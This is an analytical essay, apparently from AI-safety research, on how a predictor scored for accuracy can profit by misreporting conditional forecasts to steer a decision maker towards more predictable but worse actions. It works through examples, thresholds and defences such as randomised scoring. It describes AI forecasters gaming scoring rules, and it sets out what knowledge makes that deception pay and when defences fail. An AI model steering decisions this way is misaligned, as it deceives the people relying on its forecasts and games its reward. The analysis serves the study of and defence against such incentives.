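# What a forecaster must know about its role in a decision before it can exploit that role

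## Forecasts that decide which action is taken

A conditional forecast is a probability distribution over outcomes, given that someone takes a named action. People ask for such forecasts when they have a choice to make. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power that wants to know how likely each investment is to turn a profit before making one of them. The predictor is the person or AI system that supplies the probabilities. The decision maker reads them and picks an action, using a procedure called the decision rule. Under the simplest decision rule, the max rule, the decision maker takes the action whose forecast they like best. If the company cares only about making a profit, and the forecasts give solar a two in three chance of profit and wind a two in five chance,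 it invests in solar.

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed that organisations run "decision markets" on this plan, with one betting market for each available action. Interest also comes from AI safety, where one proposal, Oracle AI, is to restrict very capable systems to answering questions. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, expects people to ask such systems what would follow from each of several actions, when they can take only one. AI systems already forecast well enough for this to matter in practice. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and his list of open problems begins with how well they handle conditional ones. In the summer 2026 tournament of the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots, but the margin was far too small to be statistically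 significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

A plain forecast can make itself wrong by changing what people do, and a conditional forecast can avoid this. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing if the predictor forecasts that many infections are more likely than not, and distancing then keeps infections low. Otherwise they do nothing, and infections soar. No plain forecast can be right. But if the policy makers ask what will happen with distancing and what will happen without it, the correct answer is few infections with distancing and many without, whatever the predictor reports. The report still affects whether distancing is imposed, and this influence causes problems.

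### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on the outcome that followed. Under the standard definition, given in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a rule is strictly proper if a predictor can get its highest expected score only by reporting exactly what it believes. The idea goes back to 1950, when Brier looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

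The logarithmic score is strictly proper and easy to work with. The predictor receives the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened, so scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Take a predictor that believes an event has probability 0.5. Reporting 0.5 earns it 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693 on average, while reporting 0.6 earns 0.5 ln 0.6 + 0.5 ln 0.4 = −0.714. (Much of the recent literature flips the sign and speaks of a penalty to minimise. Nothing turns on this.)

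The guarantee of honesty assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event, a condition that McCarthy stated in 1956 and Boeken and colleagues quote. Conditional forecasts that guide a decision violate this assumption, and only the forecast for the chosen action can be scored. If a project manager hires developer B, nobody learns whether developer A would have finished on time. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues call such a forecast about A an "unscored" counterfactual. The predictor could have given any number for A without changing its score for B.

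### Two actions, A and B

Suppose that action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. The decision maker wants success and follows the max rule. The predictor knows the odds, and it receives the log score on its forecast for whichever action the decision maker takes. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who first analysed this incentive problem formally, used these odds in a paper of 2010, and Hudson retells their example. Here are four pairs of reports the predictor might make:

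| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | A | −0.693 |
| 0.24 | 0.25 | B | −0.562 |
| 0.39 | 0.40 | B | −0.612 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | B | −0.703 |

In the first row, the predictor reports honestly, the decision maker takes A, and the predictor's expected score is −0.693. In the second row, the predictor reports A just below 0.25 and reports B honestly. The decision maker takes B, and the predictor's expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562, the best it can achieve. The last two rows show why the predictor does better to misreport A than B. It can also bring about B by exaggerating its report on B, but the scorer will check that report, so any exaggeration lowers its expected score. If it raises the report on B past 0.5, it does worse than if it had been honest.

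From here on, "steering" means misreporting forecasts to change which action the decision maker picks, for the sake of a better score. In the example, steering halves the decision maker's chance of success. It also can't be detected from the record, because over a hundred such decisions B would succeed about 25 times, as forecast, and the predictor would look perfectly calibrated. Boeken and colleagues call such forecasts "observationally correct" but not "counterfactually correct". They work the same example with the Brier score, a quadratic rule from 1950, and steering again scores better, at −0.19 against −0.25 for honesty.

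*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a study of paid advice handled by language models, distinguishes an adviser's influence on the decision, which the client wants, from its influence on the label that determines its pay, which is dangerous. In the A/B example, the predictor doesn't tamper with anything, and the scorer records B's outcome accurately. All of the predictor's gain comes from the influence on the decision that the decision maker asked for.

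B earns the better score, despite being the worse action, because its outcome is less uncertain. An honest predictor's expected log score is the negative of the Shannon entropy of the outcome probabilities, so it is lowest for a coin flip and rises towards zero as either outcome becomes certain. An action with a 5% chance of success would earn the same expected score as one with a 95% chance, about −0.199. Gneiting and Raftery warn that forecasters' scores are directly comparable only across the same set of situations, since otherwise differences in predictability get mixed up with differences in skill. Weather, for example, is easier to forecast in some places than in others. A predictor whose reports select the action can choose the situation it is scored on.

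Steering therefore improves the predictor's score only when the decision maker prefers the less predictable action. With probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, an honest forecast already leads to the action that scores best. The example doesn't show how often the preferred action is the less predictable one in practice, but such cases are easy to find. Hudson describes an intensive care unit where extra care would cut the risk of death for a certain type of patient from 90% to 20%. An honest forecast has an expected log score of about −0.500 if the patient gets the extra care and −0.325 if not. The predictor therefore scores best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk of death above 90%, which leads the decision maker to withhold it.

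In a decision market, the incentive to favor one action can instead come from paying each expert according to how much he or she improves on the previous forecast. Chen and colleagues imagine a market that gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%, and an expert who believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the manager hires B, the expert has corrected nothing and earns nothing. So the expert pretends that B is incompetent, lowers B's figure below 70% so that the manager hires A, and is paid for correcting A's forecast. The expert gains more from A because he or she knows something about A that the market has missed, and A's outcome need not be more predictable than B's.

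### Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result

Othman and Sandholm proved that, under certain conditions, no scoring rule can fix this problem. Their theorem covers a single predictor, a decision maker who follows the max rule, and a symmetric scoring rule, meaning one whose scores stay the same if the labels "success" and "failure" are swapped. Under those conditions no scoring rule is "quasi-strictly proper", which would require that honesty about all the actions is always among the predictor's best options and that a wrong forecast for the action taken always lowers its expected score. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a flat fee of five dollars gives the predictor no reason to misreport, but also no reason to be accurate. Any symmetric rule that does penalize error on the action taken will, for some odds, reward the predictor for steering the decision.

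The symmetry condition matters a great deal. An asymmetric rule can reward success more than failure, and Othman and Sandholm themselves showed that an expert can be induced to reveal the decision maker's favourite action. But someone must then specify in advance what every outcome is worth. Hudson regards this as a notoriously hard part of aligning AI systems with human values, and scoring for accuracy alone was appealing because it seemed to make the task unnecessary. Relaxing one condition or another does allow rules that remove the gain from steering.

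Chen and colleagues extended the result for decision markets by showing that no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about every action unless the decision maker leaves every action some chance of being taken. To prove this, they consider two experts who disagree only about an action that the decision maker will certainly not take. Both experts expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment scheme can give each of them a strict reason to report their own belief.

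These theorems about incentives concern a very well-informed predictor. Hudson stipulates for most of the analysis that the predictors know the true odds under every action. Boeken and colleagues likewise ask which report maximises the expected score of a forecaster who knows the true causal model, including how the forecast affects the action. This is a sensible way to test a scoring rule, because a rule that gives even a fully informed predictor no incentive to misreport does not depend on anyone's ignorance. But the theorems show only that a profitable misreport exists, and a given predictor may not be able to find it.

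### What the predictor has to know

To get from −0.693 to −0.562 on purpose, the predictor in the example draws on five pieces of knowledge:

1. Its forecasts select the action. If the decision maker had already settled on A, reporting 0.24 for A would just be a bad forecast.
2. Success is the outcome the decision maker wants. A decision maker who wanted failure would respond to a low forecast for A by taking A.
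3. The scorer will grade only the forecast for the action taken, and will grade it for accuracy. If someone planned to try out A as well and score that forecast too, the misreport would have a cost.
4. A succeeds half the time and B a quarter of the time. Without some idea of these odds the predictor cannot tell which action is the more predictable, or what to report for B once the decision maker takes it.
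5. The forecasts are its own. The numbers that the decision maker is going to read are the ones that the predictor is now choosing.

The predictor needs a good estimate only for B. Its estimate for A can be rough, provided it is sure that A is the less predictable action, because any report for A below 0.25 works as well as 0.24.

Most of the list is trivial for a human consultant. She knows who hired her, what the client wants, what her contract says and that the report is her own. The economic literature could therefore take these things for granted. An AI system does not automatically know any of them, including the fifth. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that a system could know that people are consulting an oracle about a question without realising that the oracle is "itself". It would then treat the oracle's answer as another fact to predict, and would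 see nothing to gain by changing its own answer.

Discussions of steering tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the knowledge is available in the training data or the wording of the request, or can be inferred from either. The second is whether the predictor has that knowledge, since there is much a system could work out but never does. The third is whether anything makes the predictor act on what it knows. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor "consequence-aware" if it takes the effects of its own forecast into account when choosing what to report, and "consequence-blind" if it does not. On their account, a predictor can have an accurate model of the world, including the computer it runs on, and still be consequence-blind. Training on historical records does not determine which of the two a predictor will be, because those records contain no case in which its forecast affected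 the outcome.

The answers to the second and third questions can also differ in the other direction. Hudson lists four routes by which a trained model might come to shape outcomes to improve its score. First, the model may search over possible predictions and choose by expected score. Second, selection pressures other than gradient descent (the usual step-by-step adjustment of a model to reduce its error), such as competition between firms, may favour models that shape outcomes this way. Third, a model trained only on historical data may carry its learned behaviour into a setting where its forecasts have effects. Fourth, developers may build powerful models by a method that does not rely on gradients. Only the first route clearly needs a model that understands its situation. For the third, Hudson (2024) describes a model deployed where it "knows it can influence the outcome", but the 2025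 version of the paper requires only that the model can influence it. Keeping the model ignorant of its influence would close this route if the 2024 wording is right, but might not if the 2025 wording is.

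## Knowing that the forecasts select the action, and for whose aims

A predictor will rarely be certain that its forecasts settle the choice. A manager may ask for forecasts about two developers and then hire the cheaper one, and a predictor that expects this has less reason to lie. It may also be unsure what the manager wants. Its break-even credence is how confident it must be about each of these things before steering benefits it on average. In the A/B example, where A succeeds half the time and B a quarter of the time, we can calculate this exactly.

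### When the forecasts might not decide

Suppose the decision maker follows the forecasts with probability r and otherwise tosses a fair coin between A and B. For the predictor's expected score, it makes no difference whether r describes a real lottery or only the predictor's own uncertainty. Take the crude lie, which puts A just below 0.25 and reports B honestly. Compared with honesty, it works out as follows:

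- With probability r, the forecasts decide. The decision maker takes B instead of A, and the predictor expects −0.562 instead of −0.693, a gain of 0.131.
- With probability (1 − r)/2, the coin picks B. The report for B was honest, so nothing changes.
- With probability (1 − r)/2, the coin picks A, and the scorer grades the lie. The predictor expects 0.5 ln 0.25 + 0.5 ln 0.75 = −0.837 instead of −0.693, a loss of 0.144.

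The lie pays when 0.131r is greater than 0.144(1 − r)/2, which happens once r exceeds about 0.35.

The predictor can do better with a subtler lie. To get B chosen, it only has to report B slightly above A, anywhere on the scale. If it gives both actions practically the same number x, it is in effect making one forecast for whichever action is chosen. The best x is then the overall chance of success, which is 0.25(1 + r)/2 + 0.5(1 − r)/2, or 0.375 − 0.125r. When the predictor sees only a one in four chance that its forecasts matter (r = 0.25), x is 0.344, and the lie has a slightly better expected score than honesty, −0.6435 against −0.6441. At r = 0.24 honesty scores better. The lie's advantage grows to 0.039 at r = 0.5 and to 0.131 when the forecasts are certain to decide the action.

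These thresholds depend on the chance that the decision maker takes the disparaged action anyway, because only then does the scorer check the lie about it. Changing what happens when the forecasts don't decide changes the thresholds a lot:

| If the forecasts don't decide, the decision maker | Crude lie pays when | Best lie pays when |
|---|---|---|
| tosses a fair coin | r is above 0.35 | r is above 0.25 |
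| always takes A | r is above 0.52 | r is above 0 |
| always takes B | r is above 0 | r is above 0 |

If the fallback is B, the decision maker never takes A after the lie, so the lie doesn't lower the predictor's score. In the middle row, where the fallback is A, the crude lie needs better than even odds to raise the score, but a mild lie raises it however small r is. An honest predictor would be scored on A, a coin flip, every time. By reporting both actions at 0.5 − 0.25r, the predictor mixes in some cases of B and makes the outcomes it is scored on slightly more predictable. At r = 0.1 it reports both at 0.475 and gains about 0.001. If the fallback is a coin toss, an honest predictor is scored on both actions and gains from giving them different forecasts. The mild lie gives up that gain, so it raises the score only when r is above 0.25.

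These results come from one example and don't establish a general rule. If A succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, the thresholds with a coin toss would rise to about 0.55 for the crude lie and 0.47 for the best one, because A would be more predictable and avoiding it would gain less. Making B more predictable doesn't necessarily help the predictor. If B succeeded only one time in twenty, the thresholds would be 0.46 and 0.28, both higher than in the original example, because the predictor would have to tell a bigger lie about A to make B look better.

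### When the predictor is unsure what the decision maker wants

A question's wording does not always show which outcome the asker wants. "The bill passes" is a success to some readers and a failure to others. Suppose the forecasts are certain to decide the action, but the predictor gives probability s to "success is wanted" and 1 − s to "failure is wanted".

Honest forecasts lead a decision maker who wants success to choose A and one who wants failure to choose B. A lie that makes B look likelier to succeed reverses both choices. If the predictor has guessed the aim correctly, it gains 0.131 as before. If it has guessed wrong, it has moved the decision maker from B, the predictable action, to A, the action it lied about. With the crude lie, its expected score is then −0.837 instead of −0.562, a loss of 0.275. The crude lie raises the predictor's overall expected score only when s is above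 about 0.68, and the best lie, again with both reports near 0.344, does so only when s is above about 0.62.

The number 0.344 comes up twice because the two problems have the same structure. Both depend on the probability that the decision maker will take whichever action the forecasts show as more likely to succeed. That probability is s here and (1 + r)/2 with the coin toss. If the predictor has both doubts at once, the probability is rs + (1 − r)/2, and the predictor does better by steering than by being honest when it is above about 0.62. For example, a predictor that is 70% sure its forecasts decide the action and 65% sure the decision maker wants success gets 0.605, so it does best to be honest, though with either doubt alone it would do better by steering.

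When the decision maker is equally likely to want success or failure, honesty is best. The decision maker takes each action half the time whatever the predictor reports, so the predictor does best by forecasting both accurately. Honesty is also best when s is below one half, because the decision maker then probably wants failure, and honest forecasts already lead to the more predictable action.

But this protection depends on there being only two actions. With a third action C that succeeds 10% of the time, a predictor at even odds about the aim can gain by misreporting. If it is honest, the decision maker takes A or C, for an expected score of −0.509. If it instead reports A at 0.20 and the other two honestly, A, the least predictable action, moves to the middle of the ranking. B then looks best to someone who wants success and C still looks best to someone who wants failure, so nobody takes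 A. The expected score improves to −0.444 at no risk, even though the predictor doesn't know which aim the decision maker has.

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld has remarked that an expert with no idea of the decision maker's utility function (how much she values each outcome) has a strict incentive to report honestly about all the actions. He was assuming a different kind of scoring rule, one that pays the expert according to the utility the decision maker actually obtains, much as a share in a firm would, so his remark does not show that ignorance of her aims is enough to ensure honesty under other rules. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives the theory of such utility-based rules. In the arrangement he had in mind, the expert gives a full forecast for every action, and the decision maker takes the action that suits her best. She then scores the expected utility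 that the forecast implied against the utility she got.

An expert on those terms wants the decision maker to do well. If he doesn't know what she values, he can only help her by describing each action correctly. A predictor scored only on accuracy has no such motive, and in the example with action C it steers the decision even though it doesn't know what she values. Even under Oesterheld's rule, the expert has a strict incentive to be accurate only about actions that would be best under some aim he thinks possible. Someone who cares only whether the project succeeds or fails would never choose B over both A and C, so a small error about B would neither hurt nor help the expert.

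In practice, there is often little uncertainty about aims. Almost everyone who asks which treatment gives a patient the better chance of surviving wants to choose that treatment. A predictor that is 95% sure of the aim, and certain that its forecasts determine the action, is far above the threshold in the two-action example.

### Randomising on purpose

A decision maker can also create doubt deliberately by sometimes taking an action that the forecasts don't favour. Chen and colleagues showed how to do this in a way that makes honesty about every action the predictor's only best policy. The decision maker gives every action a nonzero probability, draws one at random, and divides the predictor's score by the probability of the action drawn. If action a has probability d, the predictor is scored on a with probability d, and that score is multiplied by 1/d. The d cancels, so the predictor's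 expected total is the sum of its ordinary expected scores for all the actions, as if the decision maker had tried every one.

Suppose the decision maker takes the favoured action 99% of the time and the other 1%. Honest forecasts for A and B then have an expected score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, and the crude lie has −0.837 − 0.562 = −1.399. The lie lowers the expected score by 0.144 whichever action it promotes, and would lower it by the same amount if the split were 60–40 or 99.9–0.1. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students who know that some questions are more likely to be graded will neglect the others, unless the assistant gives the unlikely questions correspondingly more weight.

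Mere doubt does not produce this reweighting. With the reweighting, the decision maker in the A/B example can take the favoured action almost always and still keep the predictor honest, whereas without it she could take that action no more than about 62% of the time. That limit would waste much of the value of asking the predictor.

This makes the scores larger. The score for an action with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100, and the most she might have to pay grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore use her budget to set a minimum probability for each action, which is the largest payment the action could trigger, before reweighting, divided by the budget. If that payment is $10 and the budget is $1,000, the action needs at least a 1% chance. She can give the remaining probability to the action she prefers.

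Chen and colleagues point out that, under this scheme, experts need not know the decision rule, and the decision maker need not even have one in advance. She can read the forecasts, choose any probabilities for the actions as long as each is above zero, and score the experts accordingly. Honesty is optimal as long as the experts believe that she will score them this way. Learning more about how the forecasts select the action would not help them profit from lying.

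Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, reached a similar conclusion about experts who have a stake in the decision. In his example, a company's strategy officer asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product, and the division head would gain influence if the company went ahead. Boutilier's solution is to subtract from the expert's pay whatever she stands to gain from the officer's decision. She needn't know beforehand how the officer will decide, provided she can verify afterwards which decision he took. But the officer must know what each decision is worth to her. The example also assumes that demand is the same whatever he decides, so he can always check her forecast, and this condition fails in the A/B example.

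The weak point of randomising is that the predictor has to believe the decision maker will obey the randomiser. Suppose it thinks that, if the draw selects the disfavoured action, she will take it only with probability c and will otherwise quietly take the favoured one. The score for the disfavoured action then counts with weight c instead of 1, while the score for the favoured one keeps a weight of about 1. Steering again raises the predictor's expected score when 1/(1 + c) is above 0.62, which means when c is below about 0.6. So in this example the guarantee fails even if the predictor is only moderately sceptical.

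Scepticism would often be reasonable. A project manager who promises to hire the slower developer now and then is promising to act against her interest, and Chen and colleagues concede that this is "simply not credible behavior". Such promises are least credible where steering would do most harm, because the more disastrous an action looks, the less likely anyone is to take it on the basis of a random draw, and the predictor controls how disastrous it looks. If the decision maker does take the action, though, a wild exaggeration lowers the predictor's score far more than a mild one, and the reweighting multiplies the loss.

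### What a manipulator has to know in an election

Voting theory has formal results on how much a manipulator must know. A voter who misstates her preferences resembles a predictor that steers, since her lie helps only for some combinations of the other voters' ballots. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) describes her knowledge as the set of combinations she can't rule out. The paper calls a dishonest ballot a dominating manipulation if, compared with the honest ballot, it doesn't give her a worse winner for any combination in that set and gives her a better winner for at least one.

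When the voter knows nothing about the other ballots, many common rules offer no dominating manipulation. These include the Borda count, where each ballot awards points by rank, and every rule that always elects a candidate who would beat each rival head to head. When she knows all the other ballots and there are at least three candidates, a dictatorship is the only immune rule under which every candidate can win. In that case, a computer can also find the manipulation quickly for most of the common rules.

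When a voter has only partial information about the other ballots, deciding whether a dominating manipulation exists under the Borda count is NP-hard (no known method solves every case quickly), even if the voter is missing no more than four pairwise comparisons from each ballot. Hiding a little information has this effect on most of the rules that Conitzer and colleagues studied, but not on plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate, or on veto voting, in which each voter names one to reject.

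The kind of information matters as well as the amount. A voter who knows only who is currently winning usually has no safe way to manipulate, but one who knows the current scores often does, because she can see that her favourite is too far behind and switch to someone with a chance. A predictor that knows only which action the decision maker leans towards is in a similar position to the voter who knows only the winner. Under the max rule, it only has to make B look better than A to change the choice from A to B. But if the decision maker also weighs drawbacks she hasn't disclosed, the predictor doesn't know how far it must move a forecast to change her choice.

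These results are less reassuring about predictors than they seem. A dominating manipulation must be safe in every case the manipulator thinks possible. By that standard, a predictor facing the coin toss would steer only if r were exactly 1, because the coin might pick A. A predictor that maximises its average score accepts that risk and starts lying at r = 0.25. NP-hardness also offers limited protection, because it concerns the worst cases. Conitzer and colleagues note that earlier hopes of making manipulation too hard to compute have faded, because finding a manipulation is often easy on average.

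### Do people who know all this manipulate?

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested the incentive on human traders recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. The experiment used two urns of 100 balls, each with either 32 or 68 black ones. Only the traders knew what was in the urns. A computerised principal, whose goal was to draw a black ball, consulted two markets, one for each urn, in which the traders could move the price. In the main treatments, the principal drew from only one urn and cancelled the trades on the other.

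The experimenters made manipulation as easy as they could. They excluded nearly half of the potential participants for failing a test on the rules, and the trading screen displayed the expected payout in each market. When manipulation was profitable, it paid on average five times as much as honest trading. The profit came from correcting the price that was further off, as in the example of the two developers. Predictability played no part, because an urn with 32 black balls is exactly as predictable as one with 68. The experiment therefore tests the incentive in a decision market rather than a lone predictor's incentive to prefer a safe outcome.

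In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone for eight rounds under one of four rules. The principal drew from both urns, picked one at random, picked the one with the higher price, or picked at random with odds that favoured the higher price. Here is how often the urn with fewer black balls ended with the higher price, and how often the principal actually drew from the wrong urn:

| Principal's rule | Worse urn has the higher price | Principal draws from the worse urn |
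|---|---|---|
| Draw from both | 17.4% | – |
| Pick at random | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Random, favouring the higher price | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always follow the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Traders did manipulate prices, but not much. When manipulation was profitable, the combined pricing error in the two markets was almost 6 points higher under the two rules that used the prices, from a base of about 33. When it wasn't profitable, the rules made no detectable difference. Although these traders knew nearly everything a manipulator could want to know, they left most of the money on offer unclaimed. Teschner and colleagues admit that in practice runs they too felt tempted to push prices towards the truth, even when they knew they would lose money by doing so.

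Partial randomisation did not reduce manipulation. Judging by the error rates in the table, the principal followed the higher price roughly two times in three under that rule, which corresponds to an r of about a third. This result doesn't count against the scheme that Chen and colleagues proposed, which depends on dividing the scores by the probabilities. Teschner and colleagues describe no such division, and they expected their random rule to reduce the incentive to manipulate, not remove it. The randomness only hurt the principal, who drew from the wrong urn almost twice as often as she would have by following the prices.

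In the second experiment, traders worked in pairs, 92 people under the random rule and 94 under the rule that followed the higher price. Neither trader in a pair could be sure of having the final say, because the other might undo a manipulation and profit from it. Teschner and colleagues report that this eliminated manipulation, but their data do not support so strong a claim. They estimate that following the prices changed the pricing error by −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5.0, so an increase as large as the one in the first experiment is well within the margin of error. The result is consistent with the idea that doubt about having the final say discourages manipulation, but does not establish it.

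A case they mention from outside the laboratory suggests the same thing. The American Civics Exchange, a market in political outcomes, awarded prizes according to prices at a monthly deadline. In its first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond. The exchange then switched to an unannounced, random closing time so that traders couldn't know which trade would be the last. The traders found this strategy within a month, whereas the laboratory subjects had about a quarter of an hour and a few dollars at stake.

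Suspicion also affects the person reading the forecasts. *Manipulation and Mistrust in Prediction Markets* (2022) reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices that interested parties might have manipulated. The managers made too little use of the information in the prices, and suspicion of manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when nobody had manipulated anything. A decision maker who reacts like this lowers r, which makes steering less profitable but also means she gets less from honest forecasts.

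## Knowing how the forecasts will be scored

All the thresholds above assume that the predictor receives the log score on its forecast for the chosen action, and that it knows this. Under other scoring arrangements, a different action can earn the best score. A predictor that is wrong about how it is scored may therefore steer the decision toward the wrong action and score worse than if it had forecast honestly.

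### The formula

Suppose a building project can end on budget, slightly over budget, far over budget or in bankruptcy. Action C gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and action D gives them 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A cautious decision maker would choose C and a bolder one might choose D. Here is what an honest forecast earns on average under four scoring rules:

| Scoring rule | Score if C is chosen | Score if D is chosen | Better for the predictor |
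|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.693 | −0.940 | C |
| Quadratic (Brier) score | 0.50 | 0.52 | D |
| Quadratic score, plus 1 for a correct best guess | 1.00 | 1.22 | D |
| Energy score | −0.25 | −0.46 | C |

The quadratic score in the table is twice the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. For an honest predictor, this averages to the sum of the squared true probabilities, which is 0.50 for C and 0.52 for D. The log score penalizes unlikely outcomes much more heavily. Whenever D produces one of its three 10% outcomes, the predictor receives ln 0.1, or −2.303.

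Boeken and colleagues point out that every scoring rule has its own measure of uncertainty, and that a predictor gains by steering towards actions whose outcomes are less uncertain by that measure. For the energy score, the measure is half the average distance between two outcomes drawn independently, so the score depends on how far apart the outcomes are. In the table, neighbouring outcomes are one step apart. If C led half the time to the best outcome and half the time to bankruptcy, its energy score would fall to −0.75 and the predictor would do better with D, but C's log and quadratic scores would stay the same.

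A predictor loses more from some mistakes about the scoring formula than from others. If it expects the quadratic score and moves the decision from C to D, it loses 0.247 when the scorer uses the log score. If it makes the opposite mistake and moves the decision from D to C, it loses only 0.02. So if a point of either score is worth the same and the decision maker prefers D, the predictor gains on average by steering her to C once it is 7% confident that the log score applies. If she prefers C, it must be about 93% confident that the quadratic score applies before it gains on average by steering her to D.

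Even the units of the scores matter. Multiplying every score by ten does not change which report is best for an ordinary forecaster, but multiplying the quadratic score alone by ten would raise the 7% threshold to 45%.

With only two outcomes, the predictor needs to know much less about the scoring rule. Any strictly proper rule that treats success and failure alike gives better average scores the further an action's probability of success is from 50%. A predictor facing A and B can therefore steer toward the action with the better average score without knowing which of these rules applies, although it gains 0.131 under the log score and only 0.0625 under the Brier score.

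The Brier score is a good guess for an AI predictor that doesn't know its scoring formula. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives it as the example of a proper score used to train forecasting models. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains models on questions about events that have not happened yet, uses it as the reward. But the details vary. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains a model to predict how much faster a program will run, and compares three rewards: one for naming the right range, one that adds the Brier score as in the third row of the table, and one that accounts for how far off the forecast was.

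Some implementations of the log score also set a floor under the probabilities, so that one very bad forecast can't produce an unlimited penalty. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting models, sets the floor at one in a thousand. A predictor that knows this can report zero for an outcome with a one in a thousand chance without increasing its penalty if that outcome happens, and add the spare probability to the likelier outcomes. A log score with a floor is therefore no longer exactly proper, as *AlphaBet* (2026) notes about its own version.

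### The baseline

Scorers sometimes grade a forecast on how much it improves on an earlier one, as in the decision market for hiring a developer. Suppose a baseline forecast puts A's chance of success at 0.8 and B's at 0.25, and the predictor receives its own log score minus the baseline's. The true chances are still 0.5 and 0.25. If the decision maker takes A, an honest predictor's expected log score is −0.693 and the baseline's is −0.916, so the predictor's expected gain is 0.223. If she takes B, the predictor gains nothing, because the baseline was right about B.

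The predictor now prefers A, the less predictable action. The expected gain equals the divergence of the truth from the baseline, which measures how wrong the baseline was. The outcome's predictability doesn't affect this gain, because uncertainty lowers the forecast's score and the baseline's score equally. A predictor that wrongly expected a plain log score would steer the decision maker to B and give up the 0.223. If it is unsure which arrangement applies, steering to B gives it a higher expected score only when it is more than about 63% confident of the plain score.

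In this case the baseline happens to reward honesty, since a decision maker who wants success would choose A anyway. A baseline of 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B would reward dishonesty, because an honest predictor would gain nothing, while one that understated A's chance of success and then corrected the forecast for B would expect to gain 0.701. A baseline of 0.5 for both actions would leave the original incentive unchanged, because it subtracts the same amount whichever action the decision maker takes.

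Subsidised markets use baselines so that splitting a forecast change among several traders doesn't alter the total payout. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market in which anyone may replace the current forecast. Each trader receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one. Suppose one trader raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.6, a second raises it to 0.8, and the event happens. Under the log score they receive 0.182 and 0.288, a total of 0.470, which is what one trader would have received for raising it from 0.5 to 0.8.

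The sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade in between. If she paid plain scores instead, she would have to pay every trader who merely repeated the previous forecast. She minimizes her expected cost by setting the opening forecast to her own beliefs. In a decision market, traders can then gain the most on the actions she was most mistaken about.

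Traders in such a market can see the baseline, but an AI predictor may not be able to. *Forecast-Dojo*, for example, compares a model's log score with that of the market price. A model scored this way without access to the price would have to guess where the market was wrong before it could tell which action to promote. Subtracting the score of a rival predictor with the same knowledge can instead remove the gain from steering altogether.

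### Which forecasts count, and when

Sometimes nobody records an outcome, perhaps because the project has no clear end or the client stops replying. If the scorer enters a zero in such cases, a predictor scored with the log score does best when the decision maker picks an action whose result will never be recorded, because the expected score for any uncertain outcome is below zero. Adding one point to every recorded score reverses this for B, whose expected score rises above zero to 0.438. The extra point does not change the best report for a forecaster who cannot influence what gets recorded.

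The date of scoring matters too. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of surviving one month after surgery and an 80% chance of surviving five years. With a drug, the figures are 99% and 50%. The doctor asks for all four numbers and chooses by five-year survival, but the scorer checks only the one-month forecast. The predictor can then falsely claim, without being checked, that surgery has poor five-year prospects. The doctor prescribes the drug, and the predictor's expected log score improves from −0.325 to −0.056. If the scorer instead checked only the five-year forecast, the same lie would lower the expected score from −0.500 to −0.693.

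A short horizon can help with plain forecasts. Boeken and colleagues cite work on Covid-19 that used horizons short enough that new public health measures were unlikely to affect the numbers. The doctor can't do this if she needs to know about the next five years.

A predictor may also have to forecast the same question repeatedly. *AlphaBet* trains its models to maximise the total reward across all the dates on which they forecast. Suppose a predictor scored this way has to forecast A once and B three times, and learns nothing new in between. Its total score is −0.693 for A and −1.687 for B, so it prefers A. If the scorer averaged the scores instead, the predictor would prefer B.

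A forecaster who will get to forecast again can also benefit from misleading others. Chen and colleagues note that a trader might do this so that he can make a large correction later. If a trader believes an event has a 70% chance and the market is at 50%, moving the price straight to 70% gives him an expected gain of 0.082 under the log score. If he first lowers the price to 30%, and another trader takes this as news and lowers it to 20%, he can then raise it to 70% for a total expected gain of 0.326. He needs to know that he will get another turn and that the other trader will believe him.

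### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

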